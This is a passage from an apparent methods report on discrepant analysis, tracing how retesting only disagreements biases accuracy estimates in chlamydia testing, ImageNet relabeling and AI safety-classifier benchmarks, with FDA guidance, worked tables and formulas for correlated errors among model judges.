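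A hypothetical clinic shows why such a small difference matters. Of its 10,000 patients, 500 have chlamydia. The new test detects 90% of the infected patients and gives a negative result for 99% of the uninfected ones. Culture detects 70% of infections, and the two tests' errors are independent. A perfect resolver test is used to retest every specimen that is positive on the new test and negative by culture, as in the version of the procedure that Green and colleagues describe.

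| | True value | If culture's specificity is 100% | If culture's specificity is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, against culture | 90.0% | 90.0% | 71.0% |
| Sensitivity, after retesting | 90.0% | 92.8% | 77.8% |
| Specificity, against culture | 99.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Specificity, after retesting | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The defenders are right about specificity. Culture misses 135 infections that the new test finds, and each counts as a false positive until the resolver corrects it. Both tests miss another 15 infections, but these barely affect the specificity estimate because there are more than 9,000 negative results.

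The effect of retesting on estimated sensitivity depends on whether culture gives false positives. If it never does, the infections it finds are a fair sample of all infections, so comparing the new test with culture gives the correct sensitivity. Retesting then makes the estimate too high, because it adds the 135 infections that only the new test found but not the 15 that both tests missed. If culture's specificity is 99%, however, it wrongly calls 95 uninfected patients positive. The new test correctly gives negative results for 94 of them, but each is counted as a missed infection. Retesting now brings the estimate closer to the truth, but it remains far too low because those 94 specimens are not retested. If the laboratory had retested them too, the estimate would have been 92.8% in both cases.

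A laboratory therefore cannot tell whether retesting improves the estimate of sensitivity unless it knows whether culture's specificity is 99% or 100%. Finding out would require a better reference than culture, and laboratories turned to discrepant analysis because they lacked one.

Each side concedes some points. Green and colleagues defend the specificity estimates but acknowledge how much the sensitivity estimates depend on culture. Alonzo and Pepe, who reject the procedure, accept Green's finding that it is sometimes less biased than culture alone. They add that when the resolver was imperfect, Green found larger biases than the earlier critics had. They worry most about a resolver whose errors resemble those of the new test. For example, if one DNA test reacts to contamination in a specimen, a second DNA test may well react to it too.

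Hawkins and colleagues thought neither side's generalization was safe. Two of the three authors worked for Becton Dickinson, which makes diagnostic tests, so they had no obvious reason to make evaluations harder. They still concluded that a laboratory must also retest some of the concordant specimens, and they credit Meier (1998) with suggesting a random sample.

### What the FDA decided

In February 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked four of its advisory panels how manufacturers should handle discrepant results. It published draft guidance in 2003 and a final version in March 2007, which it still lists as final. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law.

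The guidance calls four practices inappropriate:

- describing a comparison with an imperfect test in terms of "sensitivity" and "specificity"
- discarding equivocal results
- estimating accuracy or agreement from results that discrepant analysis has changed
- comparing a new test with a procedure that uses the new test's own result

The agency calls discrepant analysis "a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect reference. It knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements, even if the method used to resolve them is perfect.

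A laboratory that has already retested the specimens on which the two tests disagreed should publish the original table unchanged and report the retest results separately. In the FDA's example of 220 patients, the new test was right on eight of the nine disagreements. According to the FDA, this shows which test is right more often but not how much more often.

That is slightly too strict. When the tests agree on a patient, both are right or both are wrong, so the nine disagreements are enough to show that the new test classified seven more of the 220 patients correctly. The actual totals were 212 and 205, but neither these totals nor either test's sensitivity can be calculated from the nine patients alone. Even the seven-patient lead depends on the resolver being right. The FDA considers a resolver that is not a reference standard nearly useless for this purpose, and it gives no weight to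 rerunning one of the original tests.

By "reference standard", the agency means the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. What it recommends depends on whether such a method exists:

1. If one exists and is practical, use it on everyone.
2. If it is too expensive for that, use it on a subset. The subset could be a random sample of all patients, or all the disagreements plus a random sample of the agreements. The usual formulas for sensitivity and specificity then need adjusting.
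3. If none exists, an expert panel may be able to construct one from clinical criteria or a combination of tests. The panel must work independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects a specimen.
4. If that is impossible too, report how often the new test agrees with the comparison test, and call the result agreement.

### Percent agreement

Positive percent agreement is the share of the comparison test's positive results that are also positive on the new test. Negative percent agreement is the corresponding share of its negative results:

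$$\text{PPA} = \frac{a}{a+c}, \qquad \text{NPA} = \frac{d}{b+d}$$

Here $a$ is the number of patients positive on both tests, $b$ the number positive only on the new test, $c$ the number positive only on the comparison test, and $d$ the number negative on both. The calculations are the same as for raw sensitivity and specificity, so the FDA's example again gives 90.9% and 97.2%. Readers can tell from the new names that the comparison test may be wrong.

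This kind of agreement depends on which test's positive results are in the denominator. The new test matches 40 of the older test's 44 positive results (90.9%), while the older test matches 40 of the new test's 45 (88.9%), so the FDA wants authors to state which test is in the denominator.

Overall agreement can hide large differences in how often tests agree on positive results. The FDA describes two hypothetical tests, each of which agrees with the comparison test on 552 of 572 patients, or 96.5%. Of the patients who are positive on the comparison test, the first test is also positive for only 40 of 59 (67.8%), while the second is positive for 40 of 41 (97.6%).

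Agreement also changes with prevalence. If the study of 220 patients had included four times as many uninfected people, positive agreement would have fallen from 90.9% to 76.8%, with no change in either test. The older test would have produced 16 false positives instead of 4, and the new test's correct negative results for 12 of those 16 people would have counted as disagreements.

The choice of comparison test can matter as much as the choice of patients. *Clinical performance of Abbott ID NOW™ COVID-19 2.0 rapid molecular point-of-care test* (2025) compares one rapid test with three laboratory PCR tests on the same 1,630 people. Positive agreement was 87.7% with one PCR test, 81.2% with another and 71.6% with the test from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The last figure is lower partly because the study counted the CDC test's inconclusive results as positive. Positive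 agreement was 87.8% with a standard that combined all three PCR tests. Negative agreement stayed between 98.1% and 98.4% throughout.

A reader who saw only the 87.8% could easily mistake it for the test's sensitivity, while the 71.6% alone could make the test seem poor. The term "percent agreement" is accurate, but readers also need to know what the test was compared with.

### What laboratories did next

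Researchers kept using discrepant analysis after it was criticized. *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department* (2010) compared an in-house PCR test with a microscope-based one and used another method to resolve the disagreements. Specificity rose from 88.6% to 93.6% and sensitivity from 93.6% to 94.5%. Precision rose most, from 71.0% to 84.3%. As in Wu's data, the gain in precision is the easiest to defend, but only if the microscope test's positive results were right.

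*Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test* (2022) reports 100% sensitivity for chlamydia in urine after DNA sequencing of the discordant specimens. Yet sequencing agreed with the Xpert test on only 3 of 11 such specimens, and with a rival test from Roche on the rest. All the Xpert errors that sequencing confirmed were false positives, which lower specificity (98.3% here) but do not affect sensitivity. The 100% figure therefore means only that sequencing found no infections that Xpert had missed among the discordant specimens.

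A weak test can still score poorly after a resolver rechecks its disagreements with the reference. For *A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system* (2023), laboratories used a third PCR test to recheck 16 chlamydia specimens that the reference had called positive and the Euroarray test had called negative. The third test agreed with the reference on ten of them. The reported counts imply that sensitivity rose from 33 of 49, or 67%, to 34 of 44, or 77%. But the third test used DNA from the same preparation. If that DNA had degraded in storage, the third test could also miss the infection and so agree with the Euroarray test.

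These inflated scores can carry over into literature reviews. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)* (2019), a systematic review of chlamydia and gonorrhea tests on vaginal specimens, warns that recent studies may have overestimated accuracy because they used discrepant analysis. A reviewer cannot correct the inflation from the published scores alone, which contain no information about how many infections both tests missed.

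One alternative is to exclude each test from the standard used to evaluate it. *Evaluation of the Performance of the Cobas CT/NG Test* (2019) compared each of four DNA tests with the combined results of the other three, which determined who was infected. In urine from about 1,190 men, three of the four tests detected 98.3%, 99.1% and 99.2% of chlamydia infections.

Rotation addresses Alonzo and Pepe's objection that a test should not help define its own standard. It does not remove errors that all four tests share, and they may share some because they all detect genetic material from the bacterium. Each test is also compared with a slightly different standard. Two of the three rotations counted 119 men as infected, and the other counted 117.

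### What carries over to harm labels

The algebra applies unchanged to harm labels because it uses only counts of items. The limits of percent agreement also apply. A safety classifier could have lower positive agreement on a new benchmark because the benchmark contains fewer harmful prompts, even if the classifier and the annotators are as accurate as before.

The strongest part of the defense applies less easily to safety classifiers. Retesting gave good estimates of specificity because culture almost never called an uninfected patient positive, so it shared almost no false positives with the new test. Harm labels can't be relied on in the same way. The developers of HaloGuard and GLiGuard between them reported wrong labels in both directions, and labels that wrongly call safe prompts harmful can share false alarms with the classifier, as they do in Table B. Relabeling only the disagreements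 misses these shared errors, which makes estimates of both specificity and precision less reliable.

The larger difference is that whether a prompt is harmful depends on a policy, and a reasonable policy can classify a villain's threatening speech either way. Whether a specimen contains chlamydia does not depend on anyone's guidelines, though a laboratory may fail to detect it. Some medical diagnoses do depend partly on agreed criteria. For example, the FDA accepts World Health Organization criteria as a reference standard for heart attacks, and says that opinion and practice in the field decide what counts as the best available method. But the WHO criteria are written down and apply to every patient.

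Relabeling only the disagreements can apply a new policy to part of a benchmark and leave the rest under the old one. Suppose all the labels in the earlier benchmark of 1,000 prompts, with a raw detection rate of 85% and a specificity of 95%, are correct under a strict policy. Twenty of the prompts labeled "harmful" ask for a villain's speech. The classifier flags 12 of these and lets 8 through. A resolver with a more lenient policy reviews the disagreements, decides that such speeches are safe, and relabels the 8. The other 12 keep the label "harmful" because the classifier agrees with it, so the resolver never reviews them.

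| | Detection rate | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 speeches count as harmful | 170 of 200 (85.0%) | 760 of 800 (95.0%) |
| All 20 speeches count as safe | 158 of 180 (87.8%) | 768 of 820 (93.7%) |
| Only the 8 disputed speeches count as safe | 170 of 192 (88.5%) | 768 of 808 (95.0%) |

The mixed standard gives the classifier a higher detection rate and a slightly higher specificity than either policy would if applied consistently. This happens without anyone making a factual mistake, because the classifier gets credit under the strict policy for the 12 speeches it flagged and under the lenient policy for the 8 it let through.

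A safety policy can leave unclear how some items should be labeled. For example, the raters studied by Oesterling and colleagues disagreed about whether a chatbot may change the subject instead of refusing. Chlamydia testing has no close equivalent to this problem, which better equipment cannot solve. Until someone settles the policy question, those items have no true detection rate. An evaluator can still show how much the answer matters by scoring all of them as harmful and then all of them as safe. The FDA suggests the same approach for equivocal test results.

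Of the agency's options, a constructed reference standard probably suits harm labels best. A team could write the policy, have a panel settle the ambiguous cases without seeing any classifier's output, and apply the resulting rules to every item or to a properly weighted sample. It could then report a detection rate under that policy. A team that has only the benchmark's original labels, which are often one annotator's opinion of each item, should report positive and negative percent agreement with those labels.

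## What partial and complete relabelings of test sets reveal

Counting the errors that a classifier shares with its benchmark requires relabeling the whole test set or a random sample of it. Few teams have done either for harm labels. The best measurements come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs long used to compare image classifiers. Its validation set, which serves as the test set, has 50,000 images, each labeled in 2012 with one of 1,000 classes, such as "barbershop" or "pier".

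### Wrong labels that a classifier agrees with

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators relabel every image from scratch. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. The annotators saw nothing from the 1,000 classes in 1,886 images, and in another 4,150 they found objects from those classes, but not the one in the original label.

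In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared the new labels with the output of 103 classifiers. Excluding images with an uncertain new annotation leaves 48,912 images, of which 5,410 (11.1%) have a wrong original label. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, disagrees with the original label on 11,518 images, and 27.6% of those original labels (about 3,180) are wrong. The other 2,230 or so wrong labels must be on the 37,394 images where ResNet-50 agrees with the original label.

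In general, let $w$ be the share of all labels that are wrong, $d$ the share of items on which classifier and label disagree, and $w_d$ the share of wrong labels among those disagreements. The share of wrong labels among the agreements is then

$$w_a = \frac{w - d\,w_d}{1-d} = \frac{0.111 - 0.235 \times 0.276}{0.765} \approx 6.0\%$$

Even a perfect review of ResNet-50's disagreements would therefore miss 41% of the wrong labels. The same kind of review would miss 14% in the invented benchmark of Table A and 66% in that of Table B.

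The 41% figure depends on the accuracy of the new labels. The annotators could see suggestions from image models, so they may have accepted some wrong labels that the models also favored, which would make the figure too low. Their random mistakes would raise it. Most images are agreements, so most of these mistakes occur among agreements and look like shared errors.

An earlier relabeling gives some idea of the uncertainty. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) also collected new human annotations for the validation set, by asking people to accept or reject classes that models had proposed. By those annotations, 15.7% of the original labels are wrong. For 86% of images, the two relabelings agree on whether the original label is right, a kappa of only about 0.39.

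### Why so many apparent errors are mislabeled

A classifier can disagree with a label because the classifier is wrong or because the label is. As classifiers improve, they make fewer real mistakes but the wrong labels remain, so mislabeled items make up a growing share of the apparent errors. Across 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet and scored against the same test labels, Guo finds that this share rises from 18% for AlexNet, an early model, to 42% for the most accurate one.

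The share rises further if a team looks only at images that several classifiers get wrong. Of the images that all 66 classifiers get wrong, 61% are mislabeled. But there are few such images, so rechecking them finds only a small part of the problem:

| Images rechecked | Number | Wrong labels among them | Share of all wrong labels found | Wrong labels among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those ResNet-50 gets wrong | 11,518 | 27.6% | 59% | 6.0% |
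| Those four particular models all get wrong | about 5,280 | 41.4% | 40% | 7.4% |
| Those all 66 classifiers get wrong | 1,833 | 61% | 21% | 9.1% |

A team that did the last of these checks would find that most of the labels it looked at were wrong. After it corrected them, 9.1% of the unchecked labels would still be wrong, compared with 11.1% at the start.

Wrong labels can make up a large share of a classifier's apparent errors even when almost all of the test set is labeled correctly. About 80 of the 10,000 small images in the CIFAR-10 test set are mislabeled, judging by the votes of about 50 people per image. Yet one of Guo's strictest filters left 13 images, 7 of which were mislabeled.

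The error rate among the disagreements also doesn't determine the error rate among the agreements. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 newer images collected in the same way as ImageNet's. A ResNet-50's predictions differ from 3,681 of its labels, and 27.1% of those labels are wrong according to a separate human relabeling, almost the same as on ImageNet. But only 11.9% of all the labels are wrong, so about 190 of the wrong labels are among the agreements. A review of only the disagreements would miss about 16% of the wrong labels, compared with 41% on ImageNet. Likewise, HaloGuard's developers could have judged 77% of their classifier's apparent misses to be mislabeled whether or not nearly all of the benchmark's other labels were correct.

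A partial check can still give a lower bound on the number of wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues estimated one for ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 images chosen because an older classifier got them wrong. They counted the images on which two dissimilar models gave the same answer and the label contradicted it. After allowing for the rate at which the same two models are jointly wrong on ImageNet, they concluded that at least 433 labels, or 5.8%, were wrong. Guo then had one person label a random sample of 200 images without seeing any model's output. Of the 140 images this person could decide, 10% were mislabeled (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%).

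### What correcting every label does to scores

A complete relabeling can lower a classifier's score as well as raise it, because it also corrects the wrong labels that the classifier had matched. On the 48,114 images that contain at least one ImageNet class, EVA-02, the most accurate classifier Volkov and colleagues tested, scores 91.33% with the original labels and 91.38% with the new ones.

That tiny change is the net result of large gains and losses. EVA-02 correctly names an object in about 1,400 of the 4,150 images that contain an ImageNet class but had the wrong label. Its answers for these images all disagreed with the original labels, so relabeling only the disagreements would have raised its accuracy to at least 94.2%. The complete relabeling left it at 91.4% because at least 1,370 images on which EVA-02 had repeated the wrong label now counted as errors.

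EVA-02 probably learned some of these mistakes from ImageNet's training labels. Among images that show a single class, it beats the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 by 16 points on those that were correctly labeled but trails it by more than 10 points on those that were mislabeled. GPT-5.4's overall accuracy rose by 5.1 points with the new labels, partly because a more generous scoring rule accepts any valid object when an image shows several. Among the ten models tested, EfficientNetV2 fell from third to fifth and SigLIP2 rose from sixth to fourth.

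Guo compares one-sided and complete correction on images from ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an earlier model failed to classify at any of 324 zoom settings and positions. One-sided correction accepts the new labels as well as the original ones, so no model can lose credit, and the best model's accuracy rises from 62.5% to 70.5%. Complete correction accepts only the classes that are in the image. The same model's accuracy then rises only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because it gains credit for 26% of its former errors but loses credit for 13% of its former successes. The starting points differ because complete correction drops images with no ImageNet class.

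New labels can also change estimates of progress over time. Beyer and colleagues relabeled ImageNet images and found that recent classifiers had improved substantially less on the new labels than on the original ones. Some of the apparent progress was probably in predicting how ImageNet's annotators had labeled the images.

### From photographs to harm labels

These results show that a classifier can repeat many of a benchmark's mistakes, even when an accidental match is unlikely. When a photograph is mislabeled, a classifier that also gets it wrong could assign any of hundreds of other wrong classes. A binary harm label has only one wrong value, so if the benchmark and the classifier are both wrong, they always match.

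But neither the 41% nor the 16% can be used to correct a guardrail's score. Many of ImageNet's wrong labels name a look-alike, such as one desert viper instead of another, and a classifier can easily make the same substitution. ResNet-50 also learned from ImageNet's own training labels. A guardrail tested on a benchmark from an unrelated source might repeat fewer of the benchmark's labeling mistakes.

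Harm labels also depend more on policy, though other labels depend on it too. Volkov's annotators had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun, and the team repeatedly revised its definitions as such cases came up. Disputed answers, like wrong ones, are more common among a model's failures. In VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about images, there were 19% of questions for which fewer than half of ten annotators gave the official answer. Among the questions that six models all failed, the figure was 66%.

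In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) came closest to a complete relabeling of safety data. They used GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, as a judge to apply a written safety policy to 16,422 exchanges from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and 11,708 from WildGuardMix, including every exchange on which the safety classifiers agreed with the dataset. The last column below follows from the published agreement rates because, with only two labels, a classifier must agree with either the dataset or the judge whenever those two conflict.

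| Dataset and classifier | Agreement with dataset labels | Agreement with the judge | Judge–dataset conflicts where the classifier sided with the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF: Llama-Guard-3 | 89.2% | 86.4% | about 67% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: WildGuard | 91.7% | 90.6% | about 57% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: Beaver | 81.3% | 78.7% | about 66% |
| WildGuardMix: Llama-Guard-3 | 95.0% | 92.3% | about 69% |
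| WildGuardMix: WildGuard | 98.7% | 93.2% | about 89% |
| WildGuardMix: Beaver | 90.3% | 89.8% | about 54% |

All six scores fall, and the order of the classifiers stays the same on both datasets. WildGuard loses the most on WildGuardMix, the dataset it was built with. Its score there falls from 98.7% to 93.2%, and its lead over Llama-Guard-3 shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.9. If the same judge had reviewed only the examples where WildGuard disagreed with the dataset, instead of all of them, WildGuard's score would have risen to about 99.5%.

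The last column is probably higher than the true share of label errors in the agreements. The judge also makes mistakes, and most of them, like most annotator mistakes, occur on agreements. Its policy also counts a promise to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the response contains nothing harmful. Llama-Guard-3 and Beaver never learned this rule.

Most of the 11,708 original labels probably came from GPT-4, although Sandoval and Topcu describe them all as human. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), which introduced WildGuardMix, used human labels for a test set of only 1,725 exchanges and relied heavily on GPT-4 for the training data. The table is still evidence that reviewing only the disagreements can miss most of the labels that a second judge would change, but it cannot show how many of those labels are wrong.

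### Safety test sets that were checked selectively

WildGuardTest, the test portion of WildGuardMix, received a more limited check. Rao and colleagues had three people label each exchange and used the majority label. They then ran GPT-4 on the test set and inspected the items where its output differed from the human label. They do not report how many labels they changed.

This kind of inspection favors GPT-4, which Rao and colleagues also score on WildGuardTest. GPT-4 has the highest F1 for harmful responses, at 77.3%, followed by the safety classifier MD-Judge at 76.8% and WildGuard at 75.4%. Only 299 responses in the test set count as harmful, so changing a handful of labels could produce a half-point lead. For harmful prompts, WildGuard beats GPT-4 by 88.9% to 87.9% despite GPT-4's advantage, but WildGuard may share some of that advantage because it was trained partly on GPT-4's labels.

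The team's check of its training data was more informative. People labeled every item in a sample of 500, whether or not it seemed doubtful, so the check also covered wrong labels that no classifier disputes. GPT-4's labels matched the human ones on 92% of the items for prompt harm, 82% for response harm and 95% for refusals.

In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to choose which prompts people would read. Their dataset contains 10,166 prompts that users typed into a public chatbot. In the first round of labeling, they ran Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, on 7,599 prompts. They marked the 4,668 lowest-scoring prompts as non-toxic without reading them and labeled the rest by hand. In a trial, this method missed one of 48 toxic prompts, which is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 11%.

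Lin and colleagues exclude the unread prompts when they score classifiers. This keeps unverified labels out of the results, but it also removes any toxic prompt to which Perspective gave a very low score. The result is partial verification bias in Perspective's favor. The bias hardly matters here because Perspective caught only 2.7% of the toxic prompts at its recommended threshold.

The omission could matter more for a classifier such as HateBERT, which flags so many prompts that only 6.3% of its flags were correct. It would probably have flagged many of the unread prompts too, and its score does not include those false alarms. Lin and colleagues expected the unread prompts to have little or no effect on the evaluation, which is reasonable for a classifier that flags few prompts but less so for HateBERT.

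Lin and colleagues also used GPT-4 to search for toxic prompts among those that annotators had marked non-toxic, but they describe no matching search among the prompts marked toxic. This one-sided check could turn GPT-4's apparent false alarms into correct detections while leaving its apparent misses unchanged. They did not score GPT-4 on the dataset, but Rao and colleagues later did. For a classifier whose errors are unrelated to GPT-4's, a check like this only removes some wrong labels.

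### Removing disputed items

Some benchmark builders delete disputed items instead of relabeling them. This can raise scores by nearly as much, and like relabeling, it leaves in the test set any errors that the classifier and the original labels share. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, deleting the 22 mislabeled items would have raised the detection rate to 90.4% and specificity to 96.2%, compared with 90.9% and 96.3% after relabeling.

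Deleting disputed items can raise a classifier's score even if that classifier has no influence on which items are deleted. Items that human or machine judges disagree on are usually harder, so a test set without them is easier. Suppose a guardrail correctly classifies 95% of 900 clear items but only 60% of 100 disputed ones. Its accuracy is 91.5% on the full set and 95% after the disputed items are deleted.

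White Circle, a company that develops guardrails, built *CircleGuardBench* by having three language models (Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2) judge each response and removing those on which they disagreed. This removed responses that one or two judges got wrong but kept those that all three got wrong. A guardrail that makes the same mistakes as the judges gets credit for them. White Circle ranks two of its own guardrails on the benchmark, and their scores would benefit if their errors resemble the judges'. The company could test for this by having people label a random sample of the remaining responses.

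Items can also be removed from a test set because human annotators disagreed. Rao and colleagues dropped items from WildGuardTest if no two of the three annotators agreed, which was possible because they could also answer "unsure". *Safety-Flag* (2026) combines seven existing benchmarks. For one of them, it uses human toxicity scores from 1 to 5 and excludes every item with a score of 3. Neither rule depends on a classifier's output, so neither directly favors a particular classifier. But a guardrail in use also has to judge borderline requests, and scores on the remaining items are a weaker measure of how well it does that.

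Deleting test items can cause problems even after a complete review. *PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that checks a robot's plans for physical danger. Three models labeled the training and test plans by majority vote. Experts then reviewed every candidate test item and removed those with an incorrect or unresolved label.

The remaining labels should be accurate, but the test set now contains only plans that the three models labeled correctly. The guardrail learned from the same three models, whose majority vote matched the experts on 96.0% of a random sample of the training data. If the guardrail picked up some of the models' mistakes, the test would be unlikely to reveal them, because the experts removed the plans that the models had mislabeled. Where the experts knew the right label, they could have corrected it and kept the plan.

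## How the adjudicator and the policy affect the outcome

Rechecking only the disagreements biases the classifier's score even if every recheck is correct. Adjudicators also make mistakes, and those mistakes can favor the classifier, particularly if they have seen its answer.

### Annotators who have seen a model's answer

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The main task was to tag 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York with any of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people read each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. A control group worked unaided, while other groups saw tags suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 and were free to ignore them.

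The same GPT-4 output had an average F1 of 0.47 against the control group's tags and 0.79 against the tags of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's scores were 0.44 and 0.79. One theme, basing decisions on data, appeared in 4 excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with them. Whether the workers knew the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

Reviewers who have all seen the same suggestion also tend to agree with one another, so a high kappa among them is weak evidence that they are right. When a tag needed all five votes to count, the overlap with GPT-4's suggestions was 8% in the control group and 38% among people who saw the suggested tags already highlighted.

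Some of the new tags may have been improvements, since GPT-4 could have noticed themes the crowdworkers missed, but the experiment had no expert answers to check this against. Themes in a conversation are also vaguer than most harm policies, so a guardrail's score might change less.

Medical studies usually do have a right answer. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. These gaps include any help from the correct suggestions as well as the harm from the wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a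 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to a real product.

In a smaller study, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted the same mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. They had a median of 14 years' experience, according to Taib, Partridge and colleagues' abstract of the study, *Automation bias in action*. On cancers that the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when they used it. But on healthy cases that the tool had wrongly flagged, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The absence of a flag seems to have influenced them more than a false flag did. If people who review harm labels react the same way, showing them the classifier's verdict would mainly hide its misses.

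False alarms can also sway reviewers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63% to 23%. Among very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63%. With only 30 readings per group, these results are at best suggestive of how well experience protects a reviewer.

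Asking reviewers to decide before they see the verdict doesn't help much if they can change their minds afterward. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, radiologists followed wrong AI advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first and in 33.9% when they saw it after their own reading. Heatmaps that showed what the AI was reacting to roughly halved both figures. Explanations in words may help less. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of news classification, people who saw GPT's label with a longer explanation were more confident and switched their answers more often. The study could not separate the explanation's effect from the label's.

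Seeing a classifier's verdict can make reviewers more accurate overall and still inflate the classifier's score. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.8 points when it was wrong. But any mistake a reviewer makes by following the classifier favors the classifier. The classifier is also least reliable on disputed items. The one in Table A is right on 86% of all items but on only 41% of those where it disagrees with the label.

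The review form can also affect the outcome. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check supposed AI readings of greenhouse gas figures in company reports. Half of them had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a reading. This half rejected fewer readings, including fewer correct ones. The effect was small, but a form that requires a written reason only for overturning a label probably makes resolvers a little more likely to keep it.

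Beck and colleagues found larger differences between types of error. People caught 82% of misspelled numbers but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Disputes over harm labels are often of the second type. People who were skeptical of AI were more accurate, and a bonus for good work made no clear difference.

### Blinding and the make-up of the batch

Hiding the classifier's verdict from the resolver prevents anchoring but does not remove the selection bias. In Table A, resolving the disagreements by coin flip still inflated the scores, even though the verdict cannot influence a coin flip.

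Blinding can also fail without anyone noticing. Harm labels usually have two values, so a resolver who sees the reference label and knows that the item is in dispute can infer that the classifier's verdict was the opposite. Hiding the label as well is better, but the resolver can still notice a pattern in the batch. If it contains only apparent misses, and the first twenty are jokes that somebody marked harmful, the resolver will probably expect the next item to be harmless too.

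Breast screening offers some evidence that the mix of cases changes how people judge them. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read a set of examinations with far more cancers than usual. Without AI support, they had much higher sensitivity and much lower specificity than the original screening assessments. They also worked without the patients' previous images, so the mix may not explain the whole difference. Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers miss more cases as disease becomes rarer.

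Mixing in items on which the classifier and the label agree makes it harder to infer the classifier's verdict from the batch. The earlier example of 1,000 prompts had 30 apparent misses and 40 apparent false alarms. Suppose the team adds 30 prompts labeled "harmful" that the classifier flagged and 40 labeled "safe" that it let through. The classifier now agrees with half the labels of each kind, so even a resolver who sees a prompt's label can't tell from it whether the classifier flagged the prompt.

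If the team then discards the rulings on the 70 added prompts, those prompts only hide from the adjudicator which cases were disagreements, and the selection bias is not reduced. If the team keeps the rulings and drew the added prompts at random, the rulings also provide some evidence about shared errors.

### Model resolvers

A language model can adjudicate thousands of items without seeing the classifier's verdict. The danger is that it makes the same mistakes independently of any anchor. (Labels may anchor models too, but the evidence is mixed. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), model judges moved strongly toward a label they were shown if it was true and hardly at all if it was false.)

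Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. It applies equally to two models that miss the same harmful item. If their error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose a classifier misses 20% of harmful items and a resolver misses 10%. If their errors are independent, both miss the same 2% of harmful items, so the resolver labels one in ten of the classifier's misses harmless and they aren't counted as errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both miss the same 5.6%, and the share of the classifier's misses that aren't counted rises to 28%.

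The effect on a relabeled score is large. Here are the results for Table A, where the true values are 80% and 90%, if the resolver's mistakes are related to the classifier's but have no further connection to the labels':

| Resolver | Detection rate | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 81.9% | 91.0% |
| 90% accurate, independent of the classifier | 82.4% | 91.4% |
| Coin | 84.25% | 92.8% |
| 90% accurate, correlation of 0.3 with the classifier | 86.1% | 94.0% |

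The resolver in the last row is right nine times out of ten, yet it inflates the score more than a coin flip does, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a resolver suits the job.

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for general-purpose models. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the models' text answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average of 0.39 among nine models judging whether one sentence follows from another. Neither study paired a guardrail with a resolver.

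Choosing a resolver from another company may not reduce shared errors much. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activations it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. That share depends on each model's error rate as well as the correlation, and a model from a different family may make more errors.

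Adding more models doesn't help much either. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes in a panel of $k$ judges as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. For nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that gives 2.18 votes. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide fewer than 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. With only two possible labels, the panel would have been unanimous on every one of those 51.

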